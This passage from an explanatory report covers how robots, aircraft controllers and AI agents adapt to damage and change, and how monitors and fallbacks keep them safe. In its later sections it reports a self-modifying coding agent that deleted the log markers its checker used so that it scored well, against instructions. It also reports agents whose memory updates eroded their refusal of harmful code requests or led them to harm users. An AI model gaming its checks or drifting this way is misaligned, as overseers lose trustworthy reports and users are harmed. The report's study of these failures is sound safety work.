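Each handoff reduced the chance of success by an estimated 3.5%, though the uncertainty range included zero. Using separate measurements, Anchan and Sen predicted that dividing the work would help on tasks of about ten transactions or more. They tested only tasks with at least 20 transactions, so they confirmed that dividing the work helps on long tasks but not the length at which it starts to help.

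Their model also suggests how often to hand over. Suppose a handoff adds a failure probability h, and each step of accumulated history raises the failure rate of later steps by a. If every agent does m steps, the extra failure rate per step is roughly h/m + am/2. This is lowest when

m = √(2h/a)

If a handoff adds 2% and each step of history adds 0.2%, the best length is between four and five steps. If a longer history does no harm, one agent should do everything.

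MAKER handed the task to a new model call after every move. This would be disastrous for most work, because over a million handoffs, even a one-in-10,000 chance of losing information each time would make success almost impossible. It worked for MAKER because the positions of the disks are a short, complete record of what the next call needs, whereas a half-finished legal argument has no such record.

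Dividing a task into small steps also requires a model that can do those steps. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which an expert-designed division of a financial task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6. Systems that divided the work automatically gained at most 6.6 points.

### Choosing what to add

The best way to choose is to run the agent several times on tasks with known answers and see which tasks it fails.

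Running several copies of an agent and taking a vote improves reliability if the agent fails different tasks on different runs. An agent that is right 90% of the time on every task reaches 98.8% if copies run until one answer leads by two votes, which takes about 2.4 runs on average. If the agent fails the same tasks every time, copies will not help.

If an agent keeps failing certain tasks, it is worth testing a different model on those tasks and judging it by how many it gets right, regardless of which company made it. The system also needs a third opinion, a check or a person to settle disagreements between the models. A much weaker model is a poor choice for any of these roles because it will outvote or reject good answers.

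If software can easily test an answer, developers should usually add a deterministic check before adding another model. Extra attempts are more useful with a check that can identify the right answer, because only one attempt has to be right, whereas voting works only if the right answer is the most common one.

Sometimes a single model is the best choice. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that neither voting among models nor sending each question to one of them can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. On a mixed set of fairly easy questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so even perfect selection could gain only 4.4 percentage points. Chen built four systems to choose a model for each question, and none measurably outperformed the best single model. A developer can calculate the maximum possible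 gain from one set of graded answers before building anything.

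## How does a system adapt to damage or conditions nobody planned for?

Devitt called adaptability a higher order reliability, but didn't say how anyone could calculate it. One way is to average over environments. Let p(e) be the chance that a system meets environment e on a given mission, and R(e) its reliability there. Its overall reliability is then

R = Σ p(e) × R(e)

Here an environment includes the state of the system's own body, so a robot with a missing leg is in a different environment from an intact one. Adaptability raises R(e) in environments where the original behaviour would fail.

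Suppose a robot stays intact on 95% of its missions and succeeds on 99% of those. On the other 5% it loses a leg, and if it keeps walking as before, it always fails. Its overall reliability is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. An adaptive version has to detect the damage, find another way of walking and finish the mission with it. If these steps have success rates of 90%, 90% and 99%, its reliability with a missing leg is about 0.80, and its overall reliability rises to about 0.98.

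Adaptation can also make an intact robot less reliable, such as when it reacts to a fault that isn't there. In this example, adaptation is still worth having if it lowers reliability on intact missions by less than about 4.2 percentage points. If the robot lost a leg on only one mission in 1,000, the limit would be 0.08 percentage points.

Nobody can estimate p(e) for an unforeseen environment, but several teams have measured R(e) for particular kinds of damage by deliberately breaking robots.

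### The adaptation loop

*On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila et al., 2004) describes the usual steps for handling a fault. A robot detects an error, perhaps because its sensor readings disagree with a mathematical model of how it should be moving. It diagnoses the cause, then replaces the failed part or gives its job to other parts. If its plan no longer works, it repairs the plan or makes a new one, sometimes after moving to a safe state. It then acts and checks the result, so the steps form a loop. Software engineers use a similar loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge.

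Alexis (2020) points out in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* that a robot can respond to an internal fault only if it can observe the affected part and estimate what is wrong. Some methods avoid much of this difficulty by skipping diagnosis and reacting to poor performance, whatever its cause.

LENS, a framework for rating autonomous systems, distinguishes the adaptation trigger, which sets off a change, from the adaptation object, which is what the system changes. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop. The trigger might be a drop in a robot's speed, and the object may be the system's parameters, components, modes or tasks. A robot can be good at detecting triggers but bad at responding to them, or the reverse. For example, a robot may have thousands of alternative gaits but fail to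 switch to one because it cannot detect that it has stopped moving.

### Retuning a controller in flight

Adaptive control changes a controller's numerical settings while it runs. NASA began flying one version in 2006 on a heavily modified F-15 fighter jet.

The F-15's controller contained a reference model, which calculated how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot's stick. A fixed part of the controller worked out the necessary movements of the control surfaces and corrected ordinary errors. A small neural network then added a further correction, a weighted sum of signals such as the pilot's commands and the aircraft's motion. Eighty times a second, a learning rule adjusted each weight:

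change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × Δt

The error comes from the difference between the aircraft's motion and the reference model's. G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls the weights back towards zero to keep them from growing too large. The rule ignored errors below a threshold (a dead zone) to stop the network from constantly adjusting a healthy aircraft. It responded to the error without needing to identify the cause.

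*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports flights in which software froze the left stabilator, one of two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. They gave the healthy aircraft 2 or 3. With the surface frozen and no adaptation, one pilot first gave 6 for closing in on the other aircraft and 5 for holding position, but 3 for both on a later flight. The pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, which left the adaptive network less to improve.

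With the network on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but the ratings did not improve consistently. One pilot ran into a rolling oscillation in two of three tests. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found a network weight that could have corrected the oscillation, but the dead zone had filtered out the roll errors the network needed to learn from.

The same network did better when NASA made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to its angle in the air. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth, 2008) compares phase margins, which measure how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting flown with adaptation, the margin was 17 degrees without the network and 46 degrees with it. At the mildest setting, it was 47 degrees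 either way. The network helped most where the fixed controller had little margin. Bosworth had to hold the network's weights at average values to calculate these margins, because in flight the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009), in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, tested a redesigned network that dropped an input too closely tied to the error driving the learning, used smaller dead zones and learned more slowly during sharp manoeuvres. With the stabilator frozen, the average rating for holding formation (lower is better) was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the new one. They caution that a definitive rating would need more data, but the new network also reduced measured error. In a rolling manoeuvre, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per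 second without adaptation, no better with the first network, and 7 with the new one.

This kind of adaptation needs accurate measurements of the aircraft's motion and a sensible model of how it should respond. In one flight with the first network, the weights jumped when the failure began, changed again as the pilot flew more aggressively, and settled after about a minute. Gentle flying produces few errors to learn from. Retuning cannot replace force the aircraft has lost, so it fails once the remaining control surfaces reach their limits.

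### Sharing out the work of a lost part

Reconfiguration gives the work of a failed part to parts that still function. The arithmetic is easy to see in a simplified version of the F-15's frozen tail. Let a and b be the effects of the left and right tail surfaces, and c the rolling effect of the ailerons on the wings, all in the same units:

pitch = a + b

roll = a − b + c

To produce a pitching effect P without rolling, a healthy aircraft sets a and b to P/2 and leaves c at zero. If the left surface (a) sticks at zero, a controller that doesn't account for the failure still sets b to P/2. The aircraft then gets half the pitch it needs and an unwanted roll of the same size, much as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe. A controller that accounts for the failure can set both b and c to P, which restores the pitch and cancels the roll.

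The right surface must now deflect twice as far for the same pitch command, so it reaches its limit at half the usual command. Without ailerons or another source of roll, no setting would produce pitch alone.

A computer can do this calculation very quickly, but the calculation requires information about what has failed. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes how a legged robot can identify damage with a cheap motion sensor. The damaged robot walks with its normal gait while the sensor records its movements. A program simulates the robot with various probable types of damage, each represented by a list in which 1 means a leg link is present and 0 means it is missing. The method avoids the random test movements common in this kind of diagnosis because they could damage the robot further.

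The number of ways a robot can be damaged grows quickly with its number of parts. If a robot has six legs with three links each, and losing a link also removes everything below it, each leg has four possible states. That makes 4⁶, or 4,096, possible bodies, so the simulation has to be fast.

Once the robot identifies which legs remain, it needs a gait that suits them. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies candidate gaits, evaluates them with a fast model of the robot's motion, and keeps the better ones. The test cases included robots with one or two missing legs, and the researchers also tested the method on a real six-legged robot. The paper leaves partial damage to a leg for future work.

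Reconfiguration can cope with a combination of failures that no designer specifically considered, as long as the system's model can represent each failure. For example, a program that can mark a leg only as present or missing cannot represent a bent leg.

### Searching a stored repertoire

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large store of gaits. After it was damaged, the robot found by trial and error which gaits still worked, without diagnosing the damage.

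The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined each gait. Before the robot was damaged, a program searched for fast gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. It sorted them by the share of time that each of the six legs spent on the ground, using five levels from 0 to 100%, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible types of gait. The program found gaits for about 13,000 of these types and kept the fastest one for each.

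When the robot detected a drop in performance, it chose a gait that it predicted would be fast or whose speed was especially uncertain. It tried the gait, estimated its speed with a depth camera, and updated its predictions for that gait and similar ones. One failed trial could therefore rule out a family of gaits that relied on a broken leg. The search ended when the robot had tried a gait whose measured speed was more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait. For example, if the highest prediction was 0.24 metres per second, a measured speed of 0.22 would be enough.

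The table gives the median speed after adaptation in 40 runs for each condition, alongside the speed of a standard gait designed by hand.

| Condition | Standard gait, m/s | After adaptation, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

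For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median search took 66 seconds and eight trials. The slowest 5% took more than 134 seconds.

The standard gait is a weak comparison, since it never changes and the search beat it even on the undamaged robot. The robot's own best speed is a more informative baseline. The damaged robot kept about two-thirds of that speed with one leg missing and about half with two missing. The store was essential to this. When Cully and colleagues applied a standard search method directly to the 36 numbers, it found no gait that worked.

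The method also worked on an eight-jointed robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 kinds of joint damage, the arm usually found a way to reach within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in less than 30 seconds.

This method only requires a robot to measure how well it is doing, but the robot must survive the failed trials. A later version, reset-free trial and error, learns a model of the damaged robot and uses it to plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that this version assumes some behaviours that work well for the intact robot will also work for the damaged one. That is true mainly of complex machines such as humanoids and many-legged robots, while a cart that has lost one of its two wheels has no other behaviours to try.

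### Inferring the change from recent experience

A minute of trial and error is too slow for a robot that is about to fall over. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains a neural network that can adapt within seconds, while the robot is moving.

Liu and colleagues trained the network in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. They also varied properties such as weight distribution and joint limits far more than usual. The network received no description of the body it was controlling and had to infer this from its recent commands and the movements that followed. Its memory could span several attempts, so it could use information from a fall to do better the next time. In their example configuration, the memory reaches back about 18 seconds.

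The network's weights do not change after training, unlike those in the F-15. Only the record of recent experience changes, and this changes the robot's next movement. A robot can therefore adapt while running the same program its engineers tested, though they may not have tested it in the situation the robot now faces.

Liu and colleagues tested the LocoFormer network in simulation on ten existing robot designs it had not trained on, with 1,000 varied environments for each. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how far the robot moved towards a goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, or 0.98 if it first had five seconds to adapt. Networks trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99.

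Another network, which received a description of each robot's body but had only a short memory, averaged 0.78. Most of the gap between it and LocoFormer came from a few robots. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, this network scored 0.07 and LocoFormer scored 0.87. On the four-legged Spot, they scored 0.99 and 1.00. A longer memory thus seems to matter most for bodies that are hard to balance or unlike those in training.

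Liu and colleagues then changed real robots in several ways:

- **Locked knee:** A four-legged robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight onto its other three legs and walked after 2–3 seconds. The training had included no three-legged robots.
- **Shortened legs:** With its lower legs cut off, a robot stepped in place until it began to swing its thighs widely and move forward. The text says that this took 7–8 seconds, but a caption says tens of seconds.
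- **Locked wheels:** A wheeled robot began to walk, then went back to rolling when the wheels were free again.
- **Extra weight:** A robot changed its gait to keep its balance.
- **No ankle motor:** A robot on two legs fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third.

These impressive demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible, but the paper gives no success rates.

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a single network to control robots with two, three or four legs. Training took about 2.7 days on one graphics card, and the network ran on two real four-legged robots that could also walk on three or two legs. But the network needs a file describing the robot's links and joints. If a leg broke off during a mission, a person or program would have to update that file. A program that identifies missing links could in principle do this, and the network could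 then control the new body without retraining.

LocoFormer does not need a description, but Liu and colleagues report that training it took 500 times as much computing as training a network for one robot. They also had to design the range of simulated bodies by hand. The network can adapt somewhat beyond that range, as the locked knee shows, but nobody knows exactly how far. It also cannot respond to damage that does not affect the signals it receives.

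### Agents under unfamiliar rules

A software agent's tools can change, or it may have to work under rules it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, requires much more adaptation than the small tool changes in the Princeton reliability study.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the four abilities that the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests: exploring to get information, building a model that predicts what will happen, working out what to aim for when rewards are rare, and planning and acting. These are close to the steps of the adaptation loop, except that the agent must also discover its goal.

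Models that did well on familiar tasks performed very poorly in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had been fairly consistent on the Princeton study's airline tasks, so high reliability in one environment is weak evidence of reliability in a new one.

Agents built around an explicit search for the rules have done far better, at least on public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, an agent that scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can have a program written that simulates the game's rules, test it for errors and use it for planning. Another agent, Retrodict, records every frame of the game and checks that any proposed rule explains that record before taking more actions. This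 lets it reject many wrong ideas without making a move, whereas Cully's robot had to risk a stumble to test each new gait.

Tycho's score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus played games from a semi-private set, while Tycho played public games, which developers can study and adjust their agents to. Some of Tycho's success may therefore come from its developers' knowledge of the games.

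An agent of this kind needs accurate observations and a record of what it has done. It can change its model of the rules and its plan, but it may not do so in time or without unacceptable losses. Checking a rule against past events doesn't protect the agent if the rule changes on the next move, or if the agent has to take an irreversible action to learn what that action does.

### Which surprises remain out of reach

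A system has to finish adapting before it fails. If Cully's damaged robot had only 66 seconds to get out of danger, it would have found a new gait in time in only about half of the runs. LocoFormer's two-legged robot could survive falling before it learned to walk, but an aircraft has to adapt before it crashes.

Vassev and Hinchey (2017), in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, doubt that people can build a system that adapts to every unforeseen situation. Designers cannot tell whether a list of the surprises it should handle is complete. Vassev and Hinchey suggest preparing for classes of situations instead. The methods used on aircraft and robots all do this in some way. The F-15's network responds to any large enough error in motion, and Cully's robot responds to any measurable loss of speed. Designers still have to foresee what the system will be able to measure and change, even if they don't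 foresee the cause of a problem.

Lussier and colleagues distinguish adverse situations that appear in a system's specification from those that do not. The robot experiments come close to testing the second kind, because the robots had no prepared response to a locked knee or a missing leg. But the experimenters chose the damage, and limited it to kinds a robot might plausibly survive. Their results show how well a robot can adapt to that damage, but are much weaker evidence about damage the experimenters would not have thought of.

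## When does adaptation make a system less reliable?

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force used for research at extreme speeds and altitudes. Of the three built, only the third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

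An aircraft's control surfaces have less effect in thin air than in thick air, so a controller has to react strongly at high altitude and gently lower down. The strength of this reaction is called the gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the X-15's controller, the MH-96, set its gain without measuring the air. The controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble, a sign that the system was close to instability, and then kept the trembling below a fixed size. The gain also determined when small rocket thrusters came on to steer the aircraft in air too thin for the surfaces to work.

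### The last flight of the third X-15

About a minute after a B-52 released Adams's aircraft, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc in the thin air. The experiment had caused no trouble on lower flights, according to NASA (2015), and the designers had assumed it would be safe at any height. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

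Electrical noise tended to drive the MH-96's gain down, as real trembling would. A low gain could also switch off the thrusters, which may be why Barshi and colleagues describe them as intermittent on this flight. NASA's 1971 account mentions an unnamed flight on which noise made the controller work so badly that the pilot changed to manual thrusters. Adams did the same about two minutes after the arcing began.

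Meanwhile, the aircraft was turning off course. According to NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*, the plane's nose pointed 15 degrees to the right at the top of the climb, and 30 seconds later it was flying sideways. The ground controllers had no display of its heading and told Adams he was in "real good shape". At 230,000 feet, the X-15 went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

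Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet. He was diving upside down, but NASA thought he had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. The air was thickening quickly, so the gain needed to fall. Instead it stayed too high, and the control surfaces began to swing back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

NASA had seen a similar problem on two earlier flights. Large commands had saturated the electronics and hidden the trembling that the MH-96 used to set its gain. The gain rose too far, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

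### How much the controller explains

The adaptive controller explains the break-up well, but it only partly explains why Adams lost control. The accident board concluded that he had failed to notice the wrong heading because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the powered climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They point instead to a very high workload, a display that showed different things in different modes, and ground controllers who did not abort the flight when they saw signs of trouble. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) similarly argue that electrical, control and instrument failures shaped Adams's decisions.

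Barshi and colleagues also conclude that Adams forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the thrusters. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

The MH-96 had a good record in other respects. It flew 65 times, and NASA considered the aircraft carrying it better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. In NASA's reliability models, its mean time between failures was 200 hours, compared with 100 for the fixed-gain controller in the other aircraft. But these figures covered only part failures, and the MH-96 could set a dangerous gain with every part working. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blamed the crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

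### How adaptation goes wrong

The MH-96 set its gain from a single signal, which noise or saturation could distort. Any adaptive system can misdiagnose its situation when different causes produce the same evidence. Vassev and Hinchey give the example of a spam filter that learns from the messages a person deletes. People often delete messages they wanted to read but don't need to keep, so the filter may start hiding messages that matter to them.

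Adaptation can also be too slow or too fast. The X-15's gain tended to fall too late during re-entry because of slack in the mechanical controls. The control surfaces did not tremble until a disturbance took up the slack, so the gain stayed at its maximum while the air thickened. A system that adapts faster can change itself in response to a disturbance that is about to pass.

Researchers have found a similar trade-off in test-time adaptation, in which a model continues to train while people are using it, on inputs that nobody has labelled. One common method uses two copies of the model. The student learns from labels guessed by the teacher, and the teacher slowly absorbs the student:

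new teacher = m × old teacher + (1 − m) × student

In some test-time adaptation methods, a student model learns from incoming data with guidance from a teacher model. After each step, the teacher is updated to a weighted average of itself, with weight m, and the student. If m is 0.999, a single bad update to the student barely affects the teacher, but after 1,000 steps the original teacher makes up only about 37% of the current one. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that this method works over test runs of the usual length but lets errors build up over longer ones. Keeping the teacher fixed often prevents this, although the model may then adapt more slowly.

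The errors build up because the model learns from bad data that it produced itself. If it labels some cats as dogs and trains on those labels, it will label more cats as dogs. In the extreme case, it gives every input one of a few labels. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) call this model collapse in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. *CTTA-T* (2025) reports the same problem in models that process text. In its comparison, wrong labels caused all the existing methods to collapse on hard tasks, while the paper's own method stayed stable or declined slightly.

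Adaptation does not always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on 256 batches of distorted pictures and found no lasting decline in accuracy. One method's accuracy on noisy pictures rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other distortions. But 256 batches may be too few to reveal a slow build-up of errors, so designers should test an adaptive model for at least as long as it will run between resets.

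A system can also lose old skills while it gains new ones, because its current tasks may not use the old ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. Over three rounds of real software problems, the agent wrote down strategies from its own attempts. With these notes in its memory, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed. Another agent, which retrained its weights to get better at using a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

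The fifth kind of failure occurs when a system improves its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, the goal was to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had used tools. The researchers detected false reports by looking for special markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent removed the code that logged those markers, despite instructions not to change them, and got a high score without solving the problem. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

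Memories of past success can also make an agent less reliable. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent could see how earlier actions had been rated. A customer-service agent, for example, might see that refunds had led to good feedback and offer one that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025 chose actions that fitted the past ratings but harmed the user or the company. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so this figure doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. They saw similar results when agents built their memories through simulated conversations.

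### When the tested version no longer exists

A test provides evidence about the version tested. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) points out that most existing standards assume engineers can settle the requirements, build the system and test it before anyone uses it. A system that changes its functions in use does not fit this sequence, so the paper calls for certification to continue while the system operates.

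Simple arithmetic shows how quickly old evidence weakens. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without failing. Its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.1% of similar tasks. The agent then changes itself, and its behaviour differs on a fraction d of tasks. If each version always behaves the same way on a given task, the new one can fail only where the old one failed or where the behaviour has changed. Therefore

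new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

If an update affects 2% of tasks, the old tests show only that the new version fails on less than about 2.1% of all tasks. Twenty successive updates that each affect 0.1% of tasks weaken the guarantee just as much. The agent may have improved, but its developers need new tests to find out. They can save some work by running both versions on the same recorded tasks and examining only the differences.

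Pan and colleagues propose versioning and retesting each lasting self-update like a repair. The tests should be independent, because a higher score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit its evaluator, as the agent that removed its log markers did. They say developers should then compare the new version's failures in use with the previous version's, adjusting for how much people used each, and that a person must approve any change with serious consequences.

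Comparing the two versions in use can take a long time. Suppose the old version failed on 10 of 10,000 tasks and the new version on 5 of 10,000. Even if the update made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the new version would occur about 15% of the time. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and updates itself every night, each version will fail about once before the next replaces it. Pan and colleagues' procedure therefore works best when developers group changes into occasional releases.

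Engineers cannot retest a controller after every adjustment if it adjusts itself many times a second, so they have to test the rule that makes the adjustments and the range of settings it can reach.

### Limits on what may change

Vassev and Hinchey recommend setting a range of permitted adaptation. Within that range, the system can change itself as long as essential properties such as safety still hold. A person must change the range before the system can adapt beyond it. They add that model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states, cannot verify behaviour nobody foresaw, though engineers can test some of it in simulations with random conditions.

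The controller for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15's but makes limited use of adaptation. The rocket relies mainly on a controller with fixed gains. An adaptive addition strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended motion and weakens the response when it detects unwanted oscillation. NASA chose a simple algorithm that engineers could relate to standard measures of stability.

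In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion. The jet flew more than 100 trajectories, covering normal and extreme conditions. NASA says the flights brought the algorithm closer to being ready for use, but its account doesn't include a failure rate.

Limiting how far a system can adapt also rules out some useful changes. Suppose an adaptive component can multiply a controller's gain by anything from 0.5 to 2. Engineers can check stability across that range, though they must also check it while the gain is changing. If damage to the vehicle requires a multiplier of 3, the controller cannot fully compensate.

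A designer can also limit which parts of an agent may change, for instance by letting it update its memory but not its model. This makes changes easier to inspect and undo, but Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less safe through changes to its memory alone.

### Trial changes and rollback

Before accepting a change, a system can run the new version alongside the old one without letting it act. This takes extra computing and delays the benefit of the change. It also reveals little about what would happen after the new version acted. For example, a trial gait that never reaches a robot's motors cannot show whether the robot will fall.

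If a change does harm after the system adopts it, the operator can restore an earlier version, but this also discards useful learning. Lim and colleagues found this problem in models that reset themselves completely at regular intervals, whether or not they were close to collapse. Their own method resets only parts of the model when it detects a risk, then tries to recover important knowledge. It performed well in their tests, but it too can fail if it misdiagnoses the problem.

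A loss is harder to detect when it doesn't affect the system's main score. A coding agent could solve more software problems each week while refusing fewer harmful requests, so a rollback rule based on its coding score wouldn't restore the safer version. The tests used to decide whether to keep a change need to cover old skills and prohibited actions as well as the new task.

Rollback also cannot undo what the system has already done. Deleting a customer-service agent's memory may stop it from giving unnecessary refunds, but the company has still paid the earlier ones.

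### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance allows the main controller to be complex, adaptive and sometimes wrong, and relies on simpler parts to prevent accidents. A warehouse cart with a top speed of 2 metres per second shows how it works.

The cart's complex controller chooses a speed and direction many times a second. A separate monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. If the cart is about to get too close to stop in time, a switch hands control to a fallback that only brakes. The complex controller regains control once the path is clear. Engineers have to verify the monitor, switch and fallback, but these can be much simpler than the complex controller.

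The switching rule has to leave enough room for the fallback to work. If the cart travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at rate a, the switch must happen at a distance of at least

v × t + v² / (2a)

A cart moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, needs 2.6 metres to stop. The guarantee holds no matter how the complex controller changes itself, because the monitor checks the cart's position and speed, not the reasoning behind a command. Evidence about the monitor, switch and fallback stays valid because those parts don't change.

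The rule is valid only while its assumptions hold. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, the cart hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. The designer could always assume a wet floor and switch at 4.6 metres, but the cart would then keep stopping in crowded aisles where it could have continued safely.

The X-15 provided an early flight test of a related design. Its MH-96 control system had two complete channels for each direction of motion, and monitors that shut down channels when certain parts failed. Simple fixed-gain channels ran all the time alongside the adaptive ones as a fallback, so that switching to them after a failure would not cause a jolt. Over the 65 flights, eight electronic components failed without affecting performance, and only maintenance technicians noticed. Two other failures affected performance, and the pilot noticed one of them.

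This protection worked well against broken parts, but it did not protect Adams, because the gain could rise too high without any part breaking. The fixed-gain channels ensured a minimum gain but could not reduce an excessive one while the adaptive channels stayed on.

### Hazards the monitor misses

The X-15 supports the objection that a fallback protects only against hazards its monitor can recognise, though the monitor doesn't have to recognise their cause. A monitor that responded whenever the control surfaces swung repeatedly at their maximum speed could have detected the final oscillation, whether noise, saturation or a pilot's mistake had started it. NASA had set the fixed gains low enough to avoid instability in thick air, so switching off the adaptive channels might have stopped the oscillation. Nobody can know whether Adams would then have had time to pull out of the dive.

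The objection is stronger when the system can change its monitor's inputs. Suppose a controller would cause an accident on 1% of missions without protection. If the monitor detects 95% of these cases and the fallback then works 99% of the time, accidents fall to about 0.06% of missions. If the controller adapts and the monitor then detects only half as many of these cases, the accident rate rises to about 0.53%, even though the monitor and fallback have not changed.

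A monitor therefore needs information that the adaptive system cannot alter. The agent that removed its log markers could defeat the check because it relied on the agent's own logs. Pan and colleagues recommend passing an agent's tool calls, requests for passwords and external messages through a separate program that the agent cannot disable. Fixed rules block prohibited actions, and a second check looks for series of actions that each seem ordinary but together do not fit the authorised task. Depending on the danger, the program can record an action, pause the agent, ask a person or cut off the agent's access.

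Such a program could stop a customer-service agent from giving too many refunds. It would be less useful against another failure that Shao and colleagues observed, in which a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The agent failed to tell the user to get emergency help but attempted no prohibited action, so a monitor could catch the failure only if it could identify what the medical situation required.

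## How do adaptability and redundancy depend on each other?

In runtime assurance, redundancy depends on adaptability, because the fallback controller prevents an accident only if a monitor detects the danger and switches to it in time. The six-legged robot that learned to walk again after damage needed redundancy in order to adapt. It could find a new gait with a leg missing because five legs are enough to walk on.

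These cases suggest that a system can adapt only if it has something left to work with. Alexis writes that "resilience depends on redundancy", and Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that when conditions change, "some capacity has to be there to draw on". The cases also suggest that a spare is useless unless the system detects a loss and brings the spare into use.

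Neither claim is true of every system, but where both hold, each feature limits the value of the other. Let s be the chance that a damaged system still has parts that could do the job, and a the chance that it finds a way to use them in time. The system then recovers with probability s × a. If both are 0.5, it recovers 25% of the time. Raising either to 0.9 increases this to 45%, and raising both increases it to 81%.

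### Duplication that needs no adaptation

Suppose a lamp hangs from two cables, each strong enough to hold it. If one breaks, the other takes the weight without anything having to detect the break or switch over. De Florio (2013), in *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience*, calls this protection elasticity. It can be the best choice when resources are plentiful and the system can sense little of its surroundings.

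De Florio also describes a way to protect a computer's memory from interference. The program writes each value to several memory cells and takes the majority when it reads the value back. It does not check for interference, and the number of copies stays the same.

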